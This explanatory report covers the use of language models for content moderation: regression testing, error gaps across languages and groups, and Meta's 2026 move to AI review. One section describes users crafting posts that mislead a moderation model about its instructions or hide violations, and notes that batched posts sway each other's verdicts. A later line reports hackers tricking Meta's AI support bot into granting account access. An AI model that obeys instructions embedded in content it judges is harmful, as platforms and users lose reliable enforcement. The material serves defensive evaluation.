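Software engineers run regression tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. For moderation, the platform keeps a fixed set of labelled posts and reruns the set before any change to the model, the prompt, the threshold or the archive of past decisions takes effect. With a rented model, it should also rerun the test on a schedule, because the developer may have changed something. The set should cover every rule and exception, and include posts on which the platform has made serious mistakes. The "prompt genealogy" that Palla and colleagues propose can supply some of this material, because it records which prompt produced which verdicts.

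If a platform tests a new model on 1,000 posts, for example, the results should show which verdicts changed as well as the overall accuracy.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90.0% to 90.5%, but 85 verdicts change, 45 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. A split that close could easily happen by chance if the two models were equally accurate, so the platform has no good evidence that the new one is better. It should check what the 40 new mistakes have in common. It might accept them if they are spread over many rules, but if 30 of them involve news reports about terrorism, it should not release the model until that problem is fixed.

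Some verdicts may change even when the model and prompts stay the same. Xie and Alanwar found that running their prompts one at a time, instead of many at once, changed between 0.5% and 2.1% of decisions because of tiny rounding differences in the calculations. The platform should therefore run the old model twice to learn how many changes to expect from noise.

Even if none of 300 test posts gets a different verdict, the true rate of change could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. On a platform with a million daily posts, that would be 10,000 changed verdicts a day. The test also misses anything that appeared after the platform built the set, such as new slang. Auditors should regularly add recent posts while keeping the original ones, so that results stay comparable over time. They should also keep some posts hidden from the people who write the prompts.

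### Posts written to evade the model

Users who want to get a violation past the model can try to mislead it about what it should do, or hide the violation in text that looks harmless. The first kind of attack is possible because the policy and the post both reach the model as text in a prompt. Developers train models to give the platform's instructions priority over anything in a post, but Neumann and colleagues argue that neither this ranking nor current safeguards are reliable enough to guarantee that the model will follow the policy.

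The success rate of evasion is hard to measure because platforms don't know which posts got through. Published tests tend to measure related problems. *HateBench* (2025) tested hate speech detectors on LLM-written text, and the three best had F1 scores of 0.864, 0.852 and 0.825. The detectors made a fair number of mistakes on this text, but the scores aren't success rates for deliberate evasion. The scores also varied with the LLM that wrote the text, so a detector that works well on one LLM's output may do worse on another's.

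*SoftHateBench* (2026) tests moderation models on hostile posts worded to comply with the policy. A model that allows such a post may have applied the rule correctly. If so, the rule has a gap, and the policy writers have to decide whether to close it, knowing that a broader rule will also catch more legitimate criticism.

There is better evidence that text from one post can affect the verdict on another. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the other items in a batch but kept the model's earlier verdicts, 9% to 26% of decisions changed, depending on the model and task. None of the replacement text was written to deceive, and a deliberately misleading post could presumably do more damage. Judging each post separately is therefore a security measure, and it also makes verdicts more consistent.

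A platform can combine several defences. It can keep its own instructions in the part of the prompt reserved for them and clearly mark the post as material to judge. It can also restrict the answer to a fixed list of verdicts, as Palla and colleagues did in their experiment. This stops a post from making the model write anything else, but the post can still mislead the model into choosing the wrong verdict.

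Checking a long post in segments as well as in full makes the model less likely to miss a violation surrounded by harmless text, but it also produces more false positives. If the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless posts that have ten segments. Segments can also lose their context. In the neighbourhood forum example, the landlord's words "I'll break your legs" would look like a threat if a segment left out the sentence that introduces them as a quotation. A flagged segment should therefore lead to a closer review of the whole post, never to automatic removal.

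Human audits of the posts that the model passed can uncover evasion, but random samples often miss rare tricks. If one passed post in 10,000 is an evasion, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. User reports also help, since readers often understand what the model missed. Once people find one case, the platform can search for similar posts and add them to its regression test.

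### Human inconsistency and repeated errors

Human reviewers are inconsistent too, and some models now agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared LLMs with Bluesky's moderation service and two of the paper's authors. On whether a post was rude, the human judges agreed with one another for 83% to 92% of posts, and the LLMs matched Bluesky's verdict for 84% to 91%.

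Human reviewers and a model can have similar error rates but different effects on users. Suppose 1,000 users share slightly different versions of the same harmless joke, and reviewers wrongly remove 10% of such posts. If many reviewers judge the posts independently, they will remove about 100 of them, and nearly always between 70 and 130. If a model is also wrong about 10% of harmless jokes but treats all versions of a joke alike, there is a 90% chance that it removes none of the posts and a 10% chance that it removes all 1,000. The average is 100 in both cases.

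Real systems fall between these extremes. Reviewers who follow the same faulty guidance make the same mistake, as happened with the Hyderabad newspaper, and small differences in wording can change a model's verdict on a few of the copies. But a model applies the same policy with the same internal settings to every post, while the members of a large team have different knowledge and habits. This also helps people evade moderation, because wording that gets past the model will probably keep working until the platform notices, whereas wording that gets past one reviewer may be caught by the next.

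Reddit's older bots repeatedly removed comments that human moderators then approved. In the disputed cases that *The Gray Area* analysed, 95% of the bots' first actions were removals, whereas 69% of the human moderators' first actions were approvals. When a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, the person approved the comment immediately after the bot had removed it in 93% of cases. Human moderators also reversed each other's decisions, and the one who did so had on average served 51 days longer than the colleague who made the original decision. A community that relied on a single model would lose this check by more experienced colleagues unless it kept people to correct the model's mistakes.

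The same uniformity makes a model's mistakes easier to correct. One change to the prompt can correct the decision on every future copy of the joke, whereas retraining one human reviewer doesn't correct the others. The new prompt won't restore the 1,000 posts that the model has already removed, and most of the people who posted them may never appeal. When one appeal succeeds, the platform should therefore search for similar posts and review those removals too.

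## Uneven errors across languages, dialects and groups

A model's mistakes harm some groups more than others. A platform can remove these groups' harmless posts or leave up abuse against them, even when the system's average accuracy is good.

### How an average hides the difference

Suppose a platform checks 1,000 posts in each of two dialects, and 100 posts in each set break the rules.

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
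|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Harmless posts wrongly removed | 10 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| False-removal rate | 1.1% | 5.0% |

Accuracy is the same for both dialects, but people who write in dialect B have harmless posts removed four and a half times as often as people who write in dialect A, while readers of dialect A are exposed to the 40% of violations that stay up.

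An average can also hide a large difference in accuracy if one group is small. If a model correctly classifies 96% of English posts and 70% of posts in another language, and 95% of posts are in English and 5% in the other language, its overall accuracy is 94.7%.

### Where the differences come from

Scarce training text is one cause of uneven errors. A model trained on little Quechua text, for example, has learned from few examples of abuse or ordinary teasing in that language, so it may confuse the two.

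Training labels can also teach a model to flag a post simply because it mentions a minority group, such as Muslims. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators of the HateXplain dataset labelled 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups as hate speech.

Safety training can have a similar effect. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) describes a harmless complaint about a relationship, translated into English as "You made me hate girls." The paper argues that safety training teaches models to flag any combination of "hate" and a protected group, whatever the speaker meant.

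Bias sometimes begins with the annotators. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews work by Sap and colleagues, who found in 2019 that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. When told which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

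### Reclaimed slurs

A slur can be an attack when a stranger uses it and a sign of affection between members of the group it targets, which is known as a reclaimed use. Chance and Chang tested whether models can distinguish reclaimed from derogatory uses in 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the "f-word") and a slur against women (the "b-word"). At least five members of the targeted group judged each post, assuming that its author also belonged to the group. By majority vote, they classed about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses and the rest as derogatory.

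The researchers tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation models (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard). They included Perspective API for comparison.

Agreement with the community's verdicts was poor. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement, and was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, only Llama 3.1 scored above 0, at 0.04. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been correct 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after the researchers gave them definitions.

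Moderation models were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose ones. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model it was built on. GPT-4o did slightly better than Omni-Moderation, and Llama 3.1 and Llama Guard 3 performed almost equally. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful and was right only 37% of the time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the moderation models. WildGuard checks requests to chatbots, and the researchers counted any flag from it or from Llama Guard as "derogatory". ShieldGemma's policy prohibits racial slurs, so it may have been following the policy when it flagged reclaimed ones. Llama Guard's frequent flags on reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word are harder to justify, because its policy covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people.

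Chance and Chang then tried a prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community. F1 for identifying reclaimed posts rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat, whose changed verdicts were more often wrong than right. Some of the improvement may have come from the assumption about the author, which the human annotators had but the first prompt left out. A platform often doesn't know who the author is, so it could not safely tell a model to make that assumption.

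The researchers added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mostly because the model became more lenient. On average, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two falls were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. Leniency raised F1 in this test because most of the posts were reclaimed, but on a platform it would also let through more real attacks.

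The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their verdicts. The explanations began to repeat the prompt's wording, and "reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was *derogatory*. An explanation that repeats the policy's wording is therefore weak evidence that the model applied the policy.

The audit treated Llama Guard 3's policy as fixed and did not try to change its verdicts, although users can supply their own categories. The general-purpose models are also old, and 100 posts per slur give only rough estimates. The results are a good reason to test a newer model on reclaimed language before using it, but they don't show how well it would do.

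### Commercial moderation services

Hartmann and colleagues examined a wider range of groups. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to five commercial services, using English posts from four datasets. The table shows the results for two of the datasets. Civil Comments contains long comments with mostly explicit hate, while SBIC concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults.

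| Service | Civil Comments: harmless posts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful posts missed | SBIC: harmless posts flagged | SBIC: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

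All five services missed a larger share of the hateful posts in SBIC, where the hate is less explicit.

The services tended to flag too many posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. In the most extreme case, Google's service checked 400 posts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, and flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The services were more likely to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people, and they also missed much of the implicit hate against LGBTQ+ people.

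The researchers tested whether these differences arose because posts about some groups are harder to judge. They took sentences that mentioned a minority group and replaced it with the corresponding majority group, changing nothing else. The word "gay" raised a sentence's hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5. Words for Latino people usually lowered the score, which may help explain why the services missed more of the hate against them.

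The researchers also read a sample of about 2,000 wrong verdicts. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for between 6% and 27% of the wrongful flags, depending on the service. Another 6% to 9% involved counter-speech, in which someone quotes or answers hate to oppose it. But the researchers thought between 2% and 13% of the supposedly wrongful flags were correct, so some of the error rates above are probably too high.

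The services may have changed since 2024, and the researchers did not give them a written policy. An LLM with a policy that explicitly allows counter-speech might do better, though Chance and Chang found that a definition doesn't always help.

### Translation errors and missing local knowledge

*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) reports interviews with 22 AI specialists who worked mainly on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. The interviews give no error rates, but they help explain why models fail in these languages.

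Some failures come from translation. Kenyan researchers said that Google Translate favoured outdated forms of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, while Tanzanian researchers found that it favoured Kenyan usage over their own. It also translated the Spanish insult "pendejo" as the milder "fool". *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) found that ambiguous translations contributed to about 20% of 126 misclassified Spanish tweets.

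Even with a perfect translation, a model needs local and recent knowledge to recognise some hateful terms. The Swahili word "madoadoa" means "spots", but people used it to spread hatred around Kenya's 2007–08 election. By the 2022 election, they had switched to a phrase from a popular song. In India, "shuttlecock" can be an insult to Muslim women who wear a burka. A policy writer in another country may not know that such terms are missing from the policy.

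A platform can check whether mistranslation is causing a model's errors by asking a bilingual reviewer to check the model's own translation of each post it misjudged. If the translation is accurate but the verdict is still wrong, better translation software won't fix the error. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) includes a test in which five models translated Urdu posts and then classified the English versions.

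The way models split text into tokens can cause further errors. Tamil, Swahili and Quechua build long words from several meaningful parts, and software designed around English may split these words in the wrong places. A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that results improved significantly when her team split words by the language's grammar rules.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Models have become better at many languages. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Gemini 2.0 sorted texts in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic by topic about as well as English texts. But every model in the comparison was still better on average at English than at African languages, and sorting by topic requires little knowledge of local insults.

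*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested hate speech detection in eight language varieties used in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Tagalog and Tamil. OpenAI's o3 had F1 scores between 80% and 89%, while Pangea, an open multilingual model, scored between 54% and 74%. o3 was better in every language, and its scores varied less between languages. Counter-speech was generally the hardest category for the models.

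Sabadin and colleagues reported less encouraging results in October 2026. They tested five open systems in eleven languages on implicit hate and on harmless statements that resemble hate, such as counter-speech. The table shows results for four of the languages and the two strongest systems, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The Hindi is in Latin script, as people often write it online.

| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
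|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Moving from a small version of Qwen3Guard to this larger one raised the average AUROC in nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely above chance, so the gap between languages was wider with the larger model.

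These systems normally check requests to chatbots, so moderating hate speech is outside their intended use. Error rates would probably be lower on ordinary posts, because the test statements came from templates and were deliberately difficult. Sabadin and colleagues also run or advise a company that sells a different approach to detecting harm. But they compared the models on public test sets, and neither their commercial interest nor the difficulty of the test explains why the larger model improved so much in German and so little in Arabic.

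The gap seems to have narrowed for some languages and some of the strongest models, and to have widened for others. The evidence doesn't show that it has closed generally, and none of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026.

### What stricter settings cost

PolyGuard is the stricter of the two systems in the table. Given 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless English statements like those in this test, it would catch 79 more of the hateful ones than Qwen3Guard but wrongly flag 345 more of the harmless ones. The two systems are about equally good at ranking hateful English statements above harmless ones, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.84, so most of the difference comes from how readily each one flags a statement.

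Targets of abuse can reasonably want a stricter system, because one threat or humiliating insult may drive a person off a platform, while an appeal can restore a wrongly removed post. But the same people often write the harmless posts that a strict system removes, because they discuss their own identity, quote the abuse they receive and use reclaimed words. More lenient settings would protect their speech but leave them more exposed to attacks.

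The choice is easier if the strict setting only determines which posts go to reviewers, provided the reviewers understand the language and have time to read the posts.

Setting a separate threshold for each language can correct some unfairness. Sabadin and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier typically scored harmless statements 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold treated the two languages very differently. But no threshold would make Qwen3Guard reliable in Arabic, where it barely distinguishes hateful statements from harmless ones.

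### Local reviewers

Native speakers are much better than the models at some of these judgments. On the Arabic statements, individual annotators scored 0.86 on a measure comparable to AUROC, while the best system scored 0.59. But the larger guard models did better than the French annotators, who scored only 0.70 and labelled 55% of the harmless statements as hateful.

Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them. This only works if the platform identifies the language correctly, but specialists told Shahid and colleagues that existing tools confuse Maghrebi Arabic with Farsi and Urdu. One company had asked Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they didn't understand. A model may also be confidently wrong, and would then not send the post to a reviewer.

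Reviewers who speak the language can still misjudge posts if they lack relevant experience or have poor guidance. Both reviewers who misjudged the Hyderabad newspaper's post about the Taliban spoke Urdu. One team working on Tamil included survivors of harassment among its annotators. The survivors recognised comments such as "you are my sweetheart" as part of a pattern of harassment, which the researchers thought other annotators would have missed.

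### Audits for each group

An audit can show a platform which groups need help, though it can't fix the model. To do this, it has to measure both wrongful flags and missed violations for each group. In the table above, both systems flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in the other languages, but they also missed the most hate in Hindi. An audit that counted only wrongful flags would make Hindi speakers look like the best-treated group.

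Small samples can also make error rates appear to differ between languages when they don't. If a model has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and auditors check 100 posts per language, the best and worst results will differ by about nine percentage points by chance alone. Sabadin and colleagues recommend comparing the observed gap with the gap that remains after randomly shuffling the results among the languages.

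By one calculation, auditors need about 200 posts per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 20% instead of 10%. To detect a rate of 15%, they need about 800. To measure missed violations, all of those posts must be violations. If 1% of posts break the rules, finding 200 violations by random sampling means labelling about 20,000 posts per language, so auditors would do better to favour posts with high risk scores, as Pinterest does.

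Auditing by dialect or identity is harder because platforms often don't know who wrote a post. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) estimated dialect from the wording of tweets, but such estimates can be wrong, and users may object to a platform guessing their race. Swapping the group named in a sentence requires no information about the author. This test can show that a model reacts to the word "gay", but not how it treats posts by gay users.

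### Local examples

Training on local examples can greatly improve a model's results, but the effect is unpredictable. Ng and colleagues fine-tuned nine open models on up to 5,000 labelled social media posts per dataset. SeaLion, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, improved from 58% to 74% in Tagalog. Gemma improved from 77% to 82% in Thai but fell from 77% to 65% in Mandarin.

Ng and colleagues suggest that some training sets had too few hateful posts, but this can't explain the fall in Mandarin, where the training set was evenly divided. A more plausible explanation is that the Mandarin test included disguised spellings that were rare in the training data. A platform that fine-tunes a model for one community should therefore include harmless counter-speech and disguised abuse in the training examples, and test the new model on every other group before using it.

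## Meta's move from human review to language models in 2026

Meta used LLMs for some moderation before 2026. In May 2025 the company wrote that LLMs were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In 2026 it began replacing human review with LLMs on a much larger scale.

### The March announcement

On March 19, 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools run on LLMs and lists Accenture among the companies that had supplied reviewers. According to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026), Meta has long used thousands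 of these contractors and did not name the vendors it would use less.

Meta wrote that AI was better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content, and to areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing their tactics. The rules would stay the same. Meta also promised to compare each model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", and to let AI take the lead only after it had consistently beaten the existing systems in every test. People would still make the final decision on appeals against account bans and handle legally required reports to the police. Meta did not promise that people would decide appeals over single posts.

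The company gave results from early tests in several areas.

| Area | Result | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual solicitation | AI caught twice as much violating content as review teams, and its rate of mistakes was more than 60% lower | Whether both judged the same posts |
| Login scams | AI stopped 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught | The total number of attempts, and how many harmless messages AI blocked |
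| Impersonation | User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80% | How many fan pages and namesakes lost their accounts |
| Scam advertising | Views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7% | How many honest advertisers AI blocked |

The solicitation result is the most informative because it covers both missed violations and mistakes. Suppose the reviewers removed 90 violations and 10 harmless posts, an error rate of 10%. AI that found 180 violations with a 4% error rate would remove only seven or eight harmless posts, so it would do better on both measures. But if both judged the same posts, the reviewers must have missed at least half of the violations, which is surprisingly poor. If AI instead searched posts that the reviewers never saw, some of its advantage came from checking more posts, and the result is weaker evidence of better judgment.

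Meta also said that its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Coverage is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model can return a verdict in a language it handles badly. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, for example, one of the strongest open moderation models was barely better than chance on Hindi written in Latin script.

The same announcement introduced an AI support assistant, which resets passwords and shows users why a post was removed and how to appeal. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, hackers later tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. The breach suggests that Meta's testing of AI for account support was inadequate, but it has no bearing on the accuracy of moderation decisions.

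### What the June percentages count

On June 25 the Financial Times reported that LLMs had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests. Meta wanted AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes the figures to four people familiar with the matter, who expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited better quality.

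Other outlets described the target differently. Hutchinson wrote that AI's share of all review tasks would rise from 50% to 90%, so AI would soon make nearly all decisions about posts and ads. In eMarketer's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI*, the 90% referred to review employees, but only for certain types of content. In The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), it referred to the review workload for "specific content formats".

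The narrower reading is probably right. Most of these summaries limit the target to some types of content, and they are unlikely to have all added the same limit by mistake. The 50% figure is also better read as a share of review requests than of employees, because both heise online and the Chinese summary describe it that way.

Half of the requests for human review is less than half of all moderation, because Meta's older classifiers and file-matching software settle many items without such a request. It may also be less than half of the reviewers' hours, since the requests left for people may take longer.

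The size of the overall change depends on which types of content the target covers, and the summaries don't list them. Suppose AI handles 90% of requests involving those types and still only half of the rest. Its overall share will be 62% if those types account for 30% of requests, and 82% if they account for 80%.

It's also unclear when Meta reached 50%. The Chinese summary places the change in 2026, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places it in 2025. If The Decoder is right, LLMs were already handling half the requests when Meta announced in March that it was "experimenting" with more advanced systems. If the change happened in 2026, it took less than six months. Either way, the rollout was further along than the March announcement suggested, unless the 50% includes the simpler LLM filters Meta used in 2025 to clear harmless posts from its queues.

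The same discussions sometimes include another 90% figure. Futurism's *Suspicious Compliance* recounts that leaked documents showed in 2025 that Meta planned to give AI 90% of its privacy and integrity reviews. Those reviews assess the risks of new product features, not users' posts.

The Financial Times also reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and support but had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, including, according to heise online, decisions on appeals. Some employees thought the rollout was too fast. One told the newspaper that the models still removed harmless posts or hid them from other users. Insiders also complained that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure the models' performance, which the company denied.

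### Layoffs at Meta and TikTok

In August, the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) described Project OT, a January 2026 plan for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. In planning exercises, executives considered cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Meta laid off about a tenth of its staff on May 20. The night before, Zuckerberg had called off planning for a second round of layoffs in November. According to Stan's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026), Meta cut about 8,000 jobs and moved another 7,000 people into AI roles.

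These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how many reviewers left. They also exclude contract reviewers, who work for the vendors. heise online expected those vendors to bear the first losses, as Meta let their contracts run out. Measuring the decline in human review would therefore require both the number of hours Meta buys from vendors and the size of its own review teams.

Reuters also found that Meta's AI agents had not raised productivity as much as the company had hoped. Stan reports that the agents wrote far more code but produced few additional features. This is poor evidence about moderation, because applying a policy to a post is a much shorter and more repetitive task than developing software.

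TikTok is making similar cuts. In July 2026 it announced plans to eliminate 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, after several rounds of cuts to its moderation team in Singapore. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that TikTok cited "the latest technological innovations" but might also move more work to outside partners. Meta, by contrast, says it will use fewer vendors and strengthen its own specialist teams. Job cuts at a platform therefore don't by themselves show that a model has taken over the work, since some of it may have gone to contractors.

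### What employees told the Guardian

On November 25 the Guardian published interviews with unnamed Meta employees, who said that layoffs had severely affected the staff who review content. Some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their people, according to the passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). In a summary for Futurism, Harrison Dupré instead wrote that teams had kept half or two-thirds of their staff.

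The employees said that the AI systems had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that broke no rules. They also said that these mistakes had become harder to correct. One had repeatedly tried to reach colleagues about a problem before learning that their teams no longer existed. Another told the newspaper that even users who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach a person who could help, as Harrison Dupré reports.

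The Guardian's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also cites a count by Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025, or about 18 a month, and 657 in the first six months of 2026, or about 110 a month. The count doesn't show how many of the takedowns were wrong or whether AI made the decisions. It could also have risen because more people had heard of the group or because important elections made activists more watchful. A monthly breakdown would at least show whether the increase began before the March announcement.

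Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and that claims of political bias were baseless. It said that in its latest tests the new systems made an average of 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations. It added that users can appeal. The reply, as Harrison Dupré quotes it, includes no separate results for languages other than English and no information about the size of the teams.

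### Two meanings of "mistakes"

Meta's figures may not contradict the employees' claims. The figures mean fewer wrongful removals if Meta counts only those as mistakes, but if it also counts missed violations, wrongful removals could have increased even as total mistakes fell.

Suppose human reviewers judge a set of posts with 1,000 violations. They find 800, miss 200 and also remove 200 harmless posts. The table shows the results for AI on the same posts if it found 10% more violations and made 13% fewer mistakes.

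| | Human reviewers | AI, if "mistakes" means wrongful removals | AI, if "mistakes" means both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 800 | 880 | 880 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Harmless posts removed | 200 | 174 | 228 |

In the last column, AI makes 348 mistakes instead of 400, but it removes 14% more harmless posts than the reviewers did. Meta's phrase "when enforcing against violating content" suggests that it counted only wrongful removals, but the wording is ambiguous.

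Even on the favourable reading, users could see more wrongful removals than before. If AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per verdict but gives over 15% more verdicts, the total number of mistakes rises. This could easily happen, because Meta expects the new systems to add capacity in any language where it needs more.

### Languages, categories and judges

Meta's claim and the employees' complaint about other languages could both be true, because Meta's average could hide a decline in some languages. For example, if people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than people in the languages that supply four-fifths of the test posts but 15% more in the rest, AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall.

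The same applies to categories of violation. AI's results on adult solicitation in the March tests were much better than the averages Meta has given since, so it probably gained less in some other areas and may have done worse than people in a few. Meta promised to switch to AI only where it had proved better. An outsider would need results for each category and language, and the date AI took over each one, to check whether Meta kept that promise.

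Confirming a small improvement also takes a large sample. If people are wrong about 10% of posts and AI about 8.7%, auditors would need to check roughly 8,000 verdicts from each, on separate random samples, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about as many again for each language they assessed separately. Meta can afford that, but it has not said how many posts it used or how it chose them.

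Meta sensibly uses its most experienced reviewers to decide what counts as a mistake, but the models also learned from reviewers' decisions, so the reviewers and the models could share a misunderstanding like the one in the Hyderabad newspaper case. A better test would include specialists from outside the company, judging the posts without knowing whether a person or AI had made the original decision.

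Finally, the figures may not describe the AI that Meta is now using. The company gave the same 13% and 10% in June, when The Decoder attributed them to tests since March. In November, Meta still presented them as its latest results, although by then it had told staff to replace Gemini with Muse Spark. The two models might perform equally well, or Meta might have repeated old figures. The company says it tests every model before deployment, so it should have separate results for each.

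### What a few employees can know

The employees' accounts are good evidence about what they have seen themselves. An employee would know if their team had lost half its members, and Meta could easily correct a false claim with staffing figures. The accounts are also evidence that the new systems make the kinds of mistakes the employees describe, as every moderation system does.

The employees' accounts are much weaker evidence of how often wrongful removals happen. Users and colleagues contact employees when something has gone wrong, so an employee might see 50 wrongful removals in a month and none of the correct ones. Those 50 could come from a thousand removals or from a million. Human reviewers also removed harmless posts, so showing that the problem has grown requires a count from before the change. Employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may also judge the replacement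 harshly. Similar complaints made to the Financial Times in June offer some support, though a few of the same people may have spoken to both newspapers.

In June, insiders told the Financial Times that Meta's measurements of AI performance were inadequate. This complaint matters more than the examples of bad removals because, if it is correct, Meta's figure of 13% fewer mistakes is unreliable as well. Meta rejects the criticism, and outsiders can't resolve the dispute without seeing how it measures mistakes.

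On the whole, Meta's figures are better evidence of the systems' average performance than the employees' accounts, which are more useful for learning where the systems fail and what happens afterwards. It is plausible that AI makes somewhat fewer mistakes per verdict than tired contract reviewers did, but that a user with an unusual case in Turkish or Portuguese is now worse off.

### Appeals and restored posts

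Meta says it will continue to publish data in its Community Standards Enforcement Report as AI takes over more areas. The figures most relevant to wrongful removals are appeals and restored posts. For example, if Meta removes a million posts, users appeal 5% of the removals and a fifth of those appeals succeed, Meta restores 10,000 posts, or 1% of those removed. A rise in that share after AI takes over a category would support the employees' claims.

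A fall would be harder to interpret. The share might drop to 0.5% because Meta made fewer mistakes, or because appealing became harder and half as many users did it. Comparing the success rate of appeals helps a little, but it also matters who decides them. According to the Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, people usually handle appeals. If AI took over that work too, it might repeat its own mistakes and leave the posts down.

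Meta tracks missed violations, which appeals rarely reveal, by estimating prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating posts. In the first quarter of 2025, bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic material rose to about 0.09%, according to TechRound. Meta attributed part of the increase to adjusting its filters to reduce wrongful removals. These figures predate the 2026 rollout, so they provide a baseline, but they also show that prevalence can change for reasons unrelated to whether people or LLMs review content.

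Meta could separate the two by sending a random share of review requests to people and the rest to AI, then having independent experts judge a sample of both sets of verdicts. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* calls for regular audits based on actual performance, and this would be one way to do them. The share sent to people can be small, as long as Meta chooses it at random rather than sending them only the hard cases.

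## Reasons, appeals and outside oversight

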